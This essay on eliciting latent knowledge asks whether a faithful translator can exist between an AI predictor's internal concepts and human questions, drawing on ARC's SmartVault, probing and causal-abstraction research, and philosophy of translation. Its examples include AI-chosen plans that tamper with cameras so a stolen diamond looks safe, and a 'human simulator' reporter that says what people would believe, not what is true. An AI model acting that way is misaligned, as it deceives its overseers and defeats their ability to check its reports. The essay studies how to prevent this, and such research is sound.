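# When no faithful translator exists between an AI's world model and human concepts

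## Predictors, reporters and the translator between them

An AI model that learns only to forecast observations, such as the next images from a camera, has to form some internal account of what produces them. That account may include facts that the model's users cannot observe themselves. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained model to report such facts truthfully. Most research on ELK is about how to reward a model during training so that it gives the answer its own computation supports rather than the answer people will find convincing. This research mostly assumes that the model contains an answer to give. But there is no obvious reason why a model trained only to predict well would divide the world up as people do, into objects that stay in places and remain the same objects over time. For some ordinary human question, the model's computation might contain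 nothing that amounts to an answer.

### The SmartVault

The usual example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. Its sensors and actuators can work together in ways too complicated for a person to follow, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is a predictor, a trained model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions. A search procedure then runs through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good to human judges.

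A forecast can look good even when the diamond is gone, because some sequences of actions would swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. Adding cameras helps up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that still works when the system is capable enough to fool every camera at once.

Christiano and colleagues start from the idea that a predictor often has to represent what is really happening in order to predict well. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. A predictor could hardly forecast the rip correctly without representing the screen. So its internal state, meaning the values it computes on the way to the forecast, should include something that depends on whether the camera still shows the real room. They say that in such a case the predictor "knows" about the tampering, though they offer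 only informal criteria for the word.

They attach a reporter to get at this knowledge. The reporter is a second system that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. They can train the reporter on simple scenes, where they are sure of the right answers, and hope it still answers correctly in scenes they cannot judge.

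### Two models of one room

What counts as a correct answer depends on how the predictor works, and Christiano and colleagues pick a simple case where the predictor and the humans both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows into it. One variable might stand for whether the diamond is in the room, another for the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the variables for the actions and the first part of the video to their known values, calculates probabilities for the rest, and uses them to forecast the second part of the video. The human's net has different variables. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are messier, but they want a method that works however the predictor reasons, so failing in this simple case is enough to rule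 a method out.

The variables in a net reflect an ontology, the set of things, properties and distinctions a mind or model uses to represent the world. A translator is a function from the predictor's internal state to answers to human questions. Christiano and colleagues want one they call the direct translator, which computes a value for each variable in the human's net from variables in the predictor's net. In their example, the predictor has one variable for every position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that position. The human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers that position, and sets the human's variable to match.

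A different reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, including the forecast part of the video, and works out what a human would conclude from them. Its answers match the direct translator's wherever people judge correctly, which includes every example in a well-made training set, but differ where the video would fool people.

An example in an appendix to the same work shows how far the human simulator and the direct translator can differ. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft, and the vault has a 1% chance of stopping it. There is also a 1% chance of tampering that makes the diamond look safe. Some plans, however, repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor's net includes this mechanism, but the human's net does not. Suppose such a plan leads to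 a video that shows the diamond in place. A successful defence and a successful deception are equally likely under the human's net, so the human simulator puts the chance that the diamond is really there at about 50%. The direct translator reports the chance under the predictor's net, which is 0.01 / (1 − 0.51 × 0.99), or about 2%. A translator is faithful if its answers reflect what the predictor's own computation treats as true, as the direct translator's answer does here, and not just a story that fits the video.

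The grid of positions makes translation look easy partly because its predictor already has "diamond" among the values that a position can take. A harder test needs a predictor whose variables include no human concepts of objects.

### Translation in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues supply such a predictor in another appendix, where the whole world is Conway's Game of Life. This is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, which changes in steps by fixed rules. Each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Every other live cell dies, and every other dead cell stays dead. The rules mention no objects, but some patterns of cells hold together as they move. The best known is the glider, five live cells that regain their original shape after four steps, one cell further along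 a diagonal:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the first step, for instance, the top cell and the lower-left cell each have only one live neighbour, so they die. Two dead cells each have three live neighbours, so they come alive, and the number of live cells stays at five.

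The humans in this imagined world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and from those totals they have inferred a short list of object types. Type D has size five and moves diagonally, and type E has size thirteen and moves in a straight line along the grid. They call things that grow and shrink at random "active." They can ask where the D at location (4, 10) at time 30 will be at time 34. The right answer is (5, 11), because a D is a glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

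The predictor's state contains no Ds. It is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid: the predictor discards the histories that conflict with the totals so far and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The translator still has an easy job. It looks up the cell pattern for the object in question, runs through the histories, and adds up the probabilities of those that contain the pattern at the right place and time:

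P(object *o* at location *l* at time *t*) = the sum of P(*h*) over all histories *h* in which the pattern for *o* appears at *l* at time *t*

A working version would need more than one pattern for D, but only sixteen, because a glider passes through four shapes in each of four directions. It is hard to doubt that such answers are correct and draw on what the predictor represents, because a glider is just those cells behaving in that way, and the cells determine the totals that the predictor has to forecast. Other human categories in the example are harder to define with cell patterns. "Active" is a catch-all for observations that confuse people, and it is not clear which patterns would define it.

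### The assumption that a translation exists

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, gives the main obstacle as learning a map that connects the AI's world model with the human one. This assumes that such a map exists. In footnote 15 of the full text, attached to their account of the direct translator, Christiano and colleagues concede that they have no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do "or even why we should expect them to exist".

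They do offer an intuition, which is that both nets make good predictions, presumably because each corresponds in some way to reality. The direct translator could then chain the two correspondences, going from the predictor's variables to the world and from the world to the human's variables. This works only if what the predictor's variables determine about the world is enough to determine the human's variable, and good forecasts of camera images do not obviously guarantee that. The footnote also gives a reason for going ahead regardless. ARC's method was to look for situations in which a proposed training strategy definitely fails, so it needed only situations, like the Game of Life, where the right translation is clear. Situations where nobody could say what the reporter should do could wait until the clear ones were solved.

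Soon afterwards the Alignment Research Center (ARC) stated the intuition as a premise. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest offering $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies that survived the known counterexamples, ARC imagined that both nets reflect some underlying reality and that there is a way to map between them, though it admitted it did not know how. A reader asked in the comments whether some strategies would succeed if the model did have a concept of the diamond being in the room. A reply written on ARC's behalf said that ARC always assumes a true translation exists, good enough for straightforward questions about the physical world and fairly easy for the AI to find, and never has in mind an AI that simply lacks the concept. An AI might model the world as hyper-strings in a four-dimensional manifold, but the hyper-strings would still describe a universe with tables and chairs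 in it. A system able to work out such physics could translate it, given the right incentive, much as physicists move between quantum and everyday descriptions. On this view the worry is about incentives, because training might favour the human simulator even when translation would not be hard.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define a question as the name of one variable in a causal model of the environment, and an answer as a value for that variable. In their running example, an AI reads weather reports that don't measure sunshine, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. The developers don't observe the sunshine either, but it is still a named variable in the model. They prove that no training strategy based on feedback, if it depends only on the agent's behaviour, is certain to produce an honest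 agent, even when all the feedback during training is correct. Despite the title, this result is about training, and it leaves open whether a predictor could lack any counterpart to a human question, because the framework gives every question a variable.

### Two directions of mismatch

ARC calls the gap between the two nets "ontology mismatch". The term covers two situations that are easy to confuse, and both occur between ordinary languages. Japanese has separate words for an elder brother (*ani*) and a younger one (*otōto*), while English uses "brother" for either. If someone asks in English whether Kenji is Yuki's brother, either Japanese word is enough to answer correctly. But a translator who has only the English sentence "Kenji is Yuki's brother" cannot tell which Japanese word to use.

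A predictor may draw distinctions for which humans have no word, such as the link between memory access and tampering. In the Game of Life example, the humans believe that an Active region throws off a D at random on 2% of steps, while the cells determine exactly when it happens. A translator can still exist, because it can merge or ignore distinctions that people don't ask about. Christiano and colleagues want answers only to questions that already mean something to people, and they accept that important events may happen which people have no way to ask about. The extra distinctions make training harder because they allow a plan to fool the people who label the data, but the right answer to the question about the diamond stays the same.

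A faithful translator may not exist when nothing in the predictor corresponds to a human question. A function can merge the distinctions in its input but cannot add new ones, so if the predictor's state would be the same whether or not a particular person had changed her mind, no translator could recover the answer from it. Christiano and colleagues come close to describing such a predictor when they consider having people adopt whatever net predicts best. They warn that this net might contain none of the familiar variables like "diamond" and "robber", which would make it unclear how people could use it to label anything except the observations themselves. They also imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology, without reference to what any individual believes or prefers. They still expect a correct translation to exist in both cases.

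A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's contest raised the same difficulty for the vault, arguing that if the predictor is a giant low-level Bayes net, an answer to "where's the diamond" has no role to fill in it. This is not enough to show that a translator is missing. The Game of Life predictor has no variable for gliders either, but one can be defined from a list of sixteen patterns. To rule out a translator, one would have to show that no function of the predictor's state gives the right answers, or that any function that does relies on something the predictor's forecasts do not use.

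## What it means for no faithful translator to exist

No translator can always answer a question correctly if two situations with different answers put the predictor in the same internal state, as with the person who may or may not have changed her mind. If no such pair of situations exists, an exact translator is possible in principle, because someone could write a table that lists each state the predictor can reach alongside the answer shared by all the situations that lead to that state.

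### Two balls in two boxes

Ball A and ball B each lie in the left or right box, and the four arrangements are equally likely. A predictor has to forecast the reading on a scale under the left box. The balls weigh the same, so the predictor keeps only the number of balls in the left box.

| Arrangement | Number in left box | Is A on the left? | Are both in one box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left, B left | 2 | yes | yes |
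| A left, B right | 1 | yes | no |
| A right, B left | 1 | no | no |
| A right, B right | 0 | no | yes |

The question "Is A on the left?" has no exact translator, because the two middle rows share the state 1 but have different answers. The question "Are both balls in one box?" has one, which returns yes for 0 or 2 and no for 1. The predictor has no variable for whether the balls are together, but the count determines the answer.

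Entropy measures how far a question is from having an exact translator. If the probability of "yes" is *p*, the entropy of the answer in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

which is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The entropy of the answer given the state is the average of this quantity over the states, weighted by how likely each state is:

H(answer | state) = the sum over states *s* of P(*s*) × H(P(yes | *s*))

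For "Is A on the left?", the count is 1 half the time, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, and 0 or 2 the other half, which leaves none. The entropy is the average, 0.5 bit. The best guess from the count is always right when the count is 0 or 2 and right half the time when it is 1, so it is right 75% of the time overall. An entropy of zero means an exact translator exists, at least for every situation that has some chance of occurring.

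Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use the same quantity to ask how much a language model's internal representation of a word reveals about the word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb. Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real network, so they train a probe, a second model that predicts the answer from the representation. The probe's average error can only overestimate the entropy. If the probe succeeds, the representation must contain the information. If it fails, the probe may just be bad, so it is much easier to show that a translator exists than to show that none does.

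Whether an exact translator exists also depends on which situations are possible. If A were never on the left without B, a count of 1 would always mean that A was on the right, and "Is A on the left?" would have an exact translator. That translator would fail the first time someone put A alone in the left box. Similarly, a reporter can be exact on every scene in its training set even though no translator is exact on the scenes that matter.

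### Inputs, probabilities and questions without answers

Suppose the predictor also stores a photograph of both boxes. A translator can then use the photograph instead of the count. If the state includes the inputs, every question that the inputs settle has a translator, because a function can work out the answer from the inputs, however long that takes. Such a translator might use none of the predictor's own work.

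Defining the state without the inputs may not change this. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard transformer language models almost surely give any two different prompts different internal states at the last word. A model's state depends so smoothly on its weights that, for any two prompts, the weights that would make the states identical form a set of zero volume. Random initial weights fall outside that set with probability one, and ordinary training does not move them into it. The researchers ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no matching states. Two prompts can still share a state if engineers round the numbers in the network or give two words exactly the same starting vector.

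Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the prompt one word-piece at a time, by trying candidates until one reproduces the observed state. It needs the states at every position in the text. The last state alone also identifies the prompt, but they leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the general problem as one with a single correct solution that may be hard to compute.

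For a network like this, the state carries exactly as much information about any question as the prompt does. It can't carry more, because the network computes it from the prompt. Pimentel and colleagues had already reached this conclusion for BERT, an earlier language model, by assuming that no two of its representations are identical. They inferred that probing representations for information might not be well grounded, and that researchers needed to define how easy the information is to extract. A question can still lack a translator if the prompt doesn't settle it, or if the predictor compresses its inputs, as the one that keeps only a count does.

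If a reporter can't give an exact answer, it can always give a probability, P(yes | state), provided the question has a truth value and there is a probability distribution over situations. For "Is A on the left?" this probability is 100%, 50% or 0%, depending on the count. If someone asks whether A is red, and colour has nothing to do with where the balls lie, the probability is the same base rate whatever the state. That answer is correct as a probability but gives no information about this particular ball. The probability also depends on the distribution chosen, which is why the human's net and the predictor's net gave such different answers about the plan that repeatedly accesses one memory location.

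Some questions have no truth value in some situations. "Is the ball in the left box ball A?" presupposes that the left box holds exactly one ball. If the box is empty, this presupposition fails and neither yes nor no is right, so a function has no probability to return. A reporter could give the chance that the box holds exactly one ball, and the chance that the ball is A if it does, but those answer other questions. Questions about which of two identical particles is which may fail in this way in every situation.

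### Interpretations made to order

A network that can reach *n* different states has 2ⁿ possible translators for a yes-or-no question, since each state can map to either answer. If the state determines the right answer, one of these translators always gives it. Another always gives the opposite, and if the state includes the actions and the video, a third is the human simulator. All of them exist in the same sense, so existence alone does not distinguish the faithful one.

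Logic gives a more general version of the problem. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation. Suppose the sentences are "There is a diamond", "Every diamond is on the pedestal" and "Nothing on the pedestal is fake". If "diamond" and "on the pedestal" both refer to neuron 17 of a network, and "fake" refers to neuron 40, then all three sentences are true for any network with at least forty neurons, whatever has happened in the vault.

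The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of construction to challenge the view that a theory could meet every possible test and still be false. As Khlentzos (2025) describes the challenge in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, anyone who says that such a theory might be false must say that the interpretation that makes it true is not the intended one. They must then explain what makes an interpretation the intended one, beyond satisfying every observation and theoretical constraint. Someone who trains a reporter has to answer the same question, because agreement with human answers on the scenes people can check does not settle what the reporter's words refer to inside the predictor.

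Reinterpretation has limits. Bas van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* considers a theory that only an infinite world could make true. If there are only finitely many water molecules, a theory that requires infinitely many samples of water is false on every interpretation under which "water" means water. Putnam's argument holds in such cases only if nothing fixes what "water" refers to. Size also limits the two-ball predictor, because no assignment of answers to its three states can distinguish four arrangements. But a large network has so many possible states that this limit will rarely rule anything out.

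### Any algorithm in any network

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, have a stricter test that changes the computation partway through. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with addition. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers by working out whether to carry a one. Researchers run it on 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and on 18 + 11, which does not. They replace the part of the first run's state that is supposed to hold the carry with the same part from the second run. If they have found the right part, the network should now answer 81 instead of 91. When a network responds to all such swaps as a proposed algorithm would, researchers say the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

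Information about the carry may be spread over many neurons. To find it, researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the state in new coordinates so that one of them holds the carry. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that every layer can still lead to any output, and that the network has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order. The assumption about distinct inputs is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers. If a state identifies its input, the map itself can run the algorithm on that input and then choose a state that produces the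 matching output.

Their experiments produced such maps in practice. In one task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and later has Kristi give something away, and the model should name Juana as the recipient. The two larger Pythia language models they tested learned the task, and the two smaller ones did not. With a flexible enough map, networks of every size with random weights passed the swap test for a proposed algorithm 100% of the time. In a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect results at every step from the start of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

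Some of these maps became much less accurate when the researchers tested them on names that had not appeared in the training data. The researchers describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and suggest that generalisation should be central to such tests. That is sensible, but their maps did succeed on new sentences with familiar names, so success on held-out data does not guarantee much unless the data differ from the training set in the right way.

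### Quine's indeterminacy of translation

These results still allow that one interpretation is correct and the rest are artefacts. W. V. O. Quine denied that translation between human languages has a single correct answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his thesis as the claim that alternative translations always exist and nothing objective in the world determines which is correct.

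In Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since whenever one of these is present, so are the others. The linguist might ask whether this is the same gavagai as the one before. But that requires a translation of "same", and a rival linguist can translate that word as "part of the same series as" and still take "gavagai" to mean a stage of a rabbit. Nick Bostrom stresses in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that Quine's thesis is that there is no right translation to discover, not that it is hard to discover.

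Researchers can inspect every weight in a predictor, which gives them far more evidence than Quine's linguist had, but Quine held that even the full physical facts would leave the choice of translation open. This matters to a reporter only if the rival translations give different answers to a question. Whether the predictor's state refers to diamonds or to stages of diamonds, it can imply that one is on the pedestal now. Quine allowed that translations have less room to differ on sentences closely tied to observation. There is more room on questions about identity over time. Each stage of a diamond is distinct from any earlier stage, so the answer depends on how the translator treats "same".

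### Restricting translators to simple maps

One remedy is to limit how complicated a translator can be. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, build this into a definition. They say that a network's state contains a world model if there is a simple function *g* of the state and a simple function φ of the world such that

*g*(state in situation *w*) = φ(*w*) for every situation *w*

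Without the word "simple", every state would qualify, since one could pick any *g* and let φ be whatever *g* returns. They suggest linear functions, single neurons or small networks for *g*. When the world is too complicated to describe mathematically, they suggest that φ be a function a person can understand. If φ is the right answer to a human question, their definition becomes the existence criterion with a limit on complexity.

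Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input, and "emergent" if none can read it from the output. By a theorem of Floris Takens, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct a system with *n* dimensions. A network that merely stores recent readings could therefore seem to have discovered the hidden system, and the first condition excludes such cases. An answer can be correct without being learned in this sense, but then it reveals little about the predictor's own computation.

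Simplicity can also come in degrees. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) chooses a set *V* of functions that a reader may apply to the state. It defines the entropy relative to *V* as the lowest average −log P(right answer) that any function in *V* achieves. If *V* contains every function, this is the ordinary entropy. The paper gives the example of intercepted, encrypted messages, which may determine an opponent's plans completely but give almost no usable information to a reader who cannot decrypt them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about network states that encode an answer in a highly non-linear form.

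Suppose a new predictor for the two balls stores two bits, one for whether A is on the left and one for whether the balls are in the same box. Together the bits determine where B is, so the ordinary entropy of "Is B on the left?" given both bits is zero. But B is on the left when both bits are 1 or both are 0, so neither bit alone gives any information about B. A reader who can only compute a weighted sum of the bits and turn it into a probability does best, on this measure, by answering 50% every time, so the entropy relative to that reader is one bit.

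It is harder to say how simple the function should be. Sutter and colleagues concluded in 2025 that there was no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the same dispute in neuroscience, where some researchers think linear maps are too permissive and others too restrictive. It also notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear representations, though none was then known to play a causal role in a pretrained large language model.

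The Game of Life shows why a strict limit on a translation's complexity would be wrong. The right translation for "Is there a glider here?" checks a patch of cells for sixteen patterns, and no weighted sum of the cells, compared with a threshold, can do that. Swapping one cell on which two glider patterns differ leaves one with four live cells and the other with six, so neither is still a glider. The swap doesn't change the combined total of their weighted sums, so if both gliders were above the threshold, at least one of the new patterns must be too. Requiring translations to be linear would rule out this one, which is clearly correct. A simple translation that keeps working in new situations is good evidence that the state represents something, but a complicated translation can also be right.

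### Information carried and information used

A state carries information if some function can compute it from the state, and the predictor uses the information if its forecasts depend on it. Suppose the predictor that counts balls also records which box A is in, but still forecasts the scale from the count alone. "Is A on the left?" now has an exact translator, which reads that record. Li and colleagues describe this possibility more generally, suggesting that a state might have two parts, where one contains a world model and the forecast depends only on the other.

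This matters because training corrects a predictor only through its forecasts. If the note about A were wrong in unfamiliar situations, the forecasts would be no worse, so training would not fix the note. A translator that reads the note may be right, but it isn't faithful, because the computation that produces the forecast does not depend on the note being true.

The obvious way to test whether a network uses a state is to change the state and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment on a network that Alec Radford and colleagues had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing the neuron at one made the network write positive text, and fixing it at zero made the network write negative text. Li and colleagues call a world model "causal" if it predicts some aspect of the output in this way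 and "causally complete" if it determines all of the output. The neuron was causal but not causally complete, since the mood of a review does not determine its next character.

Interventions can also create the connection they seem to reveal. Sutter and colleagues imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. But a linear map can combine it with a direction in the model's state that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping values along the combined direction then makes the verb change with the subject's gender, as if the model followed a rule that "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are". They call this a parasite feature. They also found a map that produced this effect in Pythia-1b, an ordinary language model, without adding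 a neuron.

The researchers found a less artificial case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation of the state seemed to locate the carry, because swaps changed the answers as they should. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions the map relied on, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% when they removed two random dimensions. The two dimensions were therefore enough to control the answer, even though the network hardly needed them to add. Because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, the researchers treat the small drop as strong evidence, but not proof, that the network didn't use those dimensions. They conclude that a feature must pass the swap test to be faithful, but that passing isn't enough to show it is faithful, even when the map is linear.

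### ARC's criteria for knowledge

In an appendix on what "knowledge" means, Christiano and colleagues list features that together strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, rather than choosing a class of maps. For example, the question has to be clearly about something in the real world, with observable effects that people roughly understand, and the two answers have to be very different. The model also has to understand how people talk about the subject.

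The other features concern the forecast. The thing in question has to affect which forecasts would do well. Some feature of the model's computation has to correlate robustly with the thing, and that correlation has to be the reason the model makes smaller errors. On the particular input, the same feature has to make the forecast fit the actual world much better than it would fit a world in which the worse answer was true.

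The robber's fake screen meets these conditions because the forecast of the rip depends on the screen, and would be poor if the camera were still showing the real room. The question "Is A on the left?" does not meet them for the predictor that counts balls, because the scale gives the same reading whichever ball is in the box.

The criteria require information that the predictor carries and uses, and they tie it to something in the world, which rules out the interpretation that treated neuron 17 as a diamond. But Christiano and colleagues have no way to test the criteria on an arbitrary network, and say that human judgment is the final arbiter until someone solves the problem. They also do not present the criteria as necessary for knowledge. A model might fail one of them and still know the answer, so the criteria are less useful for proving that no faithful translator exists.

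Christiano and colleagues apply the same outlook to identity over time. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether this is the same chair they sat on a minute ago. They think the AI ought to say yes, even though it may not treat the chair as a single lasting object. For people, "it's the same chair" explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05, and the answer would be clearly wrong if someone had swapped in a lookalike. An AI could therefore answer without any concept of a chair, as long as its state differs between the ordinary history and the swap.

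### Five ways for translation to fail

"No faithful translator" can describe several different problems, and a reporter could still give people something in each of them.

| Failure | Example with the balls | What a reporter could still give |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | The state holds only the count, and someone asks whether A is on the left. | A probability, which is 50% when the count is 1 |
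| Unused information | The state also notes where A is, but the forecasts depend only on the count. | An answer that training has no means of keeping correct |
| Rival translations | The state tracks brief stages of balls, and "same ball" could mean the same stage or the same series of stages. | A separate answer under each translation |
| Presupposition failure | Someone asks whether the ball in the left box is A, but the box is empty. | The fact that the box is empty |
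| Translator out of reach | The state holds an encrypted record of where both balls are. | Whatever a reader can work out without the key |

Each failure requires different evidence. Information has been lost if two situations produce the same state but have different answers. Unused information can be detected only by intervening on the state, with precautions against parasite features. Showing that there are rival translations requires finding two that fit the predictor equally well but disagree about the question. A presupposition failure depends on the question and the world, so studying the predictor alone may not reveal it. If the translator exists but is out of reach, the evidence has to concern how much computation it takes or how hard it is to find through training.

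## The view that a good predictor must allow translation

Some of these failures may be impossible for a predictor that forecasts well. Objects and their positions explain most of what a camera shows, so a predictor that lost track of them would forecast badly. People who find this argument persuasive expect a translator to exist for almost any ordinary question about the physical world, even if it is hard to train a reporter to use it.

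### Composition through reality

The Alignment Research Center expected a translation to exist because the predictor's model and the human's model both correspond to the world, so the two correspondences can be chained. Even if both models describe the same world correctly, this works only if the predictor's description is specific enough to determine the answer to the question being asked.

The usual comparison is with physics. A physicist who knew the state of every atom in a room could work out whether it contained a table, even though the laws for atoms never mention tables, because the state of the atoms determines everything about the table. But a less detailed description can be enough for prediction without allowing this kind of translation. For a fixed amount of gas, temperature and volume determine the pressure, but not which half of the container holds a particular molecule. A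 predictor that only had to forecast a pressure gauge could do so perfectly from the temperature and volume, and no translator could then work out where the molecule was. The state of every atom and the temperature both correspond to reality, so the comparison supports the view only if the predictor's state is more like the former.

A better version of the argument starts from the forecasts. Suppose the best forecast anyone could make from the predictor's inputs changes whenever the answer to a question changes. The predictor computes its forecast from its state, so it makes the same forecast in any two situations that put it in the same state. If its forecasts are always the best possible, two situations with different answers must therefore put it in different states, and an exact translator exists. Many ordinary questions come close to meeting the first condition, because a missing diamond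 or a broken chair eventually affects what someone sees.

Real predictors are imperfect, and there is little pressure on them to track a difference that barely changes their forecasts. Suppose a stone is equally likely to be a diamond or a fake, and the inputs show which it is. The fake gives off an odd glint in one video out of a thousand, and the diamond never does. A predictor that ignores the difference will give the glint a chance of 1 in 2,000 every time. Its forecasts are worse by only about 0.0005 bits per video on average, while a person who wants to know whether the stone is real is missing a whole bit. But over 5,000 videos of the same stone, a fake has a 99% chance of glinting at least once, and a predictor that has to forecast the whole series loses almost a full bit by ignoring the difference. So the argument gets stronger as predictors have to forecast further ahead and from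 more kinds of evidence.

Putting "reality" in the middle of the chain also creates a problem. Demski (2022) points out in *ELK Thought Dump* that any formal version of the chain must give the underlying reality some format, such as a grid of cells or a set of fields. The account of what words mean would then depend on an assumption about what the world is made of. Demski proposes comparing two agents through a shared language instead. If Alice says that a tree is on her left and Bob says that it is on his right, they can both translate into "west" and see that they agree. They need to know which way each of them is facing, but they don't need a description of the world that is independent of any viewpoint.

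Demski turns this into a definition of translation. Take a large probability model that covers both the events people ask about and every step of the predictor's computation. The translation of the predictor's state is then

answer to question *X* = P(*X* | the record of the predictor's computation)

This definition always gives an answer, which is as good as the large model. But if the predictor uses an unfamiliar ontology, the large model must already include worlds with that ontology and assign probabilities to human events in them. Demski acknowledges that this means solving a translation problem before anyone can use the definition to translate anything.

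Another way to specify the correspondence is to look for the same pattern of causes in the predictor and in the world. In a simple hurricane simulation, changing the air pressure at one point has effects that spread through the program much as they would through the hurricane. Demski once thought this was the right account, but notes that it fails when a model reasons backwards. A program that infers yesterday's wind from today's damage works from effects to causes, so its steps don't follow the order of events, though it may still be right about the wind. A predictor can therefore represent the world well even if no part of its computation behaves like the thing it represents.

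### What capable agents must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove the chain's first link, from the model to the world, in one setting. An agent chooses actions in an environment with finitely many states. It always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. They define a world model as an approximation of those probabilities, which give the chance P that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

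The method gets the probabilities out of the agent by offering it bets. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 30% of the time, and that the agent's goal is to press one of two buttons and then win the matching bet on the next 20 pushes. The left button bets that the door will open at most *k* times, and the right button bets that it will open more than *k* times. When *k* is 5, the right button is the better choice, with a 58% chance of success. When *k* is 6, the left button is better, with a 61% chance. An ideal agent therefore switches from right to left when *k* rises from 5 to 6, and dividing 6 by 20 recovers the 30%.

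For an agent that makes mistakes, let *n* be the longest sequence of subgoals that it can handle, and let its chance of success be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance on every such goal. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who sees only its choices can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a chance of one half and an agent that makes no mistakes, this is about 0.07 when *n* is 101 and 0.007 when *n* is 10,001. They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

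This is strong evidence that an agent can't be good at many long tasks without knowing how its environment works. But the recovered model uses the same list of states as the goals, which the experimenters supplied. If that list includes "diamond on the pedestal", an agent that reliably achieves goals about the diamond must encode how actions affect the diamond. The same proof yields only a model of pixels if the states are arrangements of pixels. Richens and colleagues say that they recover the environment's true dynamics, not the agent's subjective model, and that they have not shown the agent uses the recovered model to plan.

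The difference between goals about the world and goals about observations matters when the agent cannot see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that receive only observations of the state and may choose at random. The result holds even if every state looks the same, because the goals are about the real states. The agent must know the real probabilities to choose the better bet, even though it may never find out whether it won. Cifuentes adds that if the goals are about observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

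The SmartVault's predictor is closer to the second case, because people train it on video and judge plans by the video they lead to. A good video predictor has a world model in the theorem's sense almost by definition, but it is a model of video. To guarantee that it also had a model of diamonds, someone would have to test it on goals about the diamond's real location, which requires the knowledge the reporter is supposed to provide.

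### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The philosopher Donald Davidson had an argument that does not rely on an account of reality. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued against the idea that two groups might divide up the world so differently that neither could express the other's beliefs. He proposed that speakers of different languages share a conceptual scheme if one language can be translated into the other. A completely different scheme would then be a language that nobody could translate into ours, and Davidson asked what would justify calling it a language.

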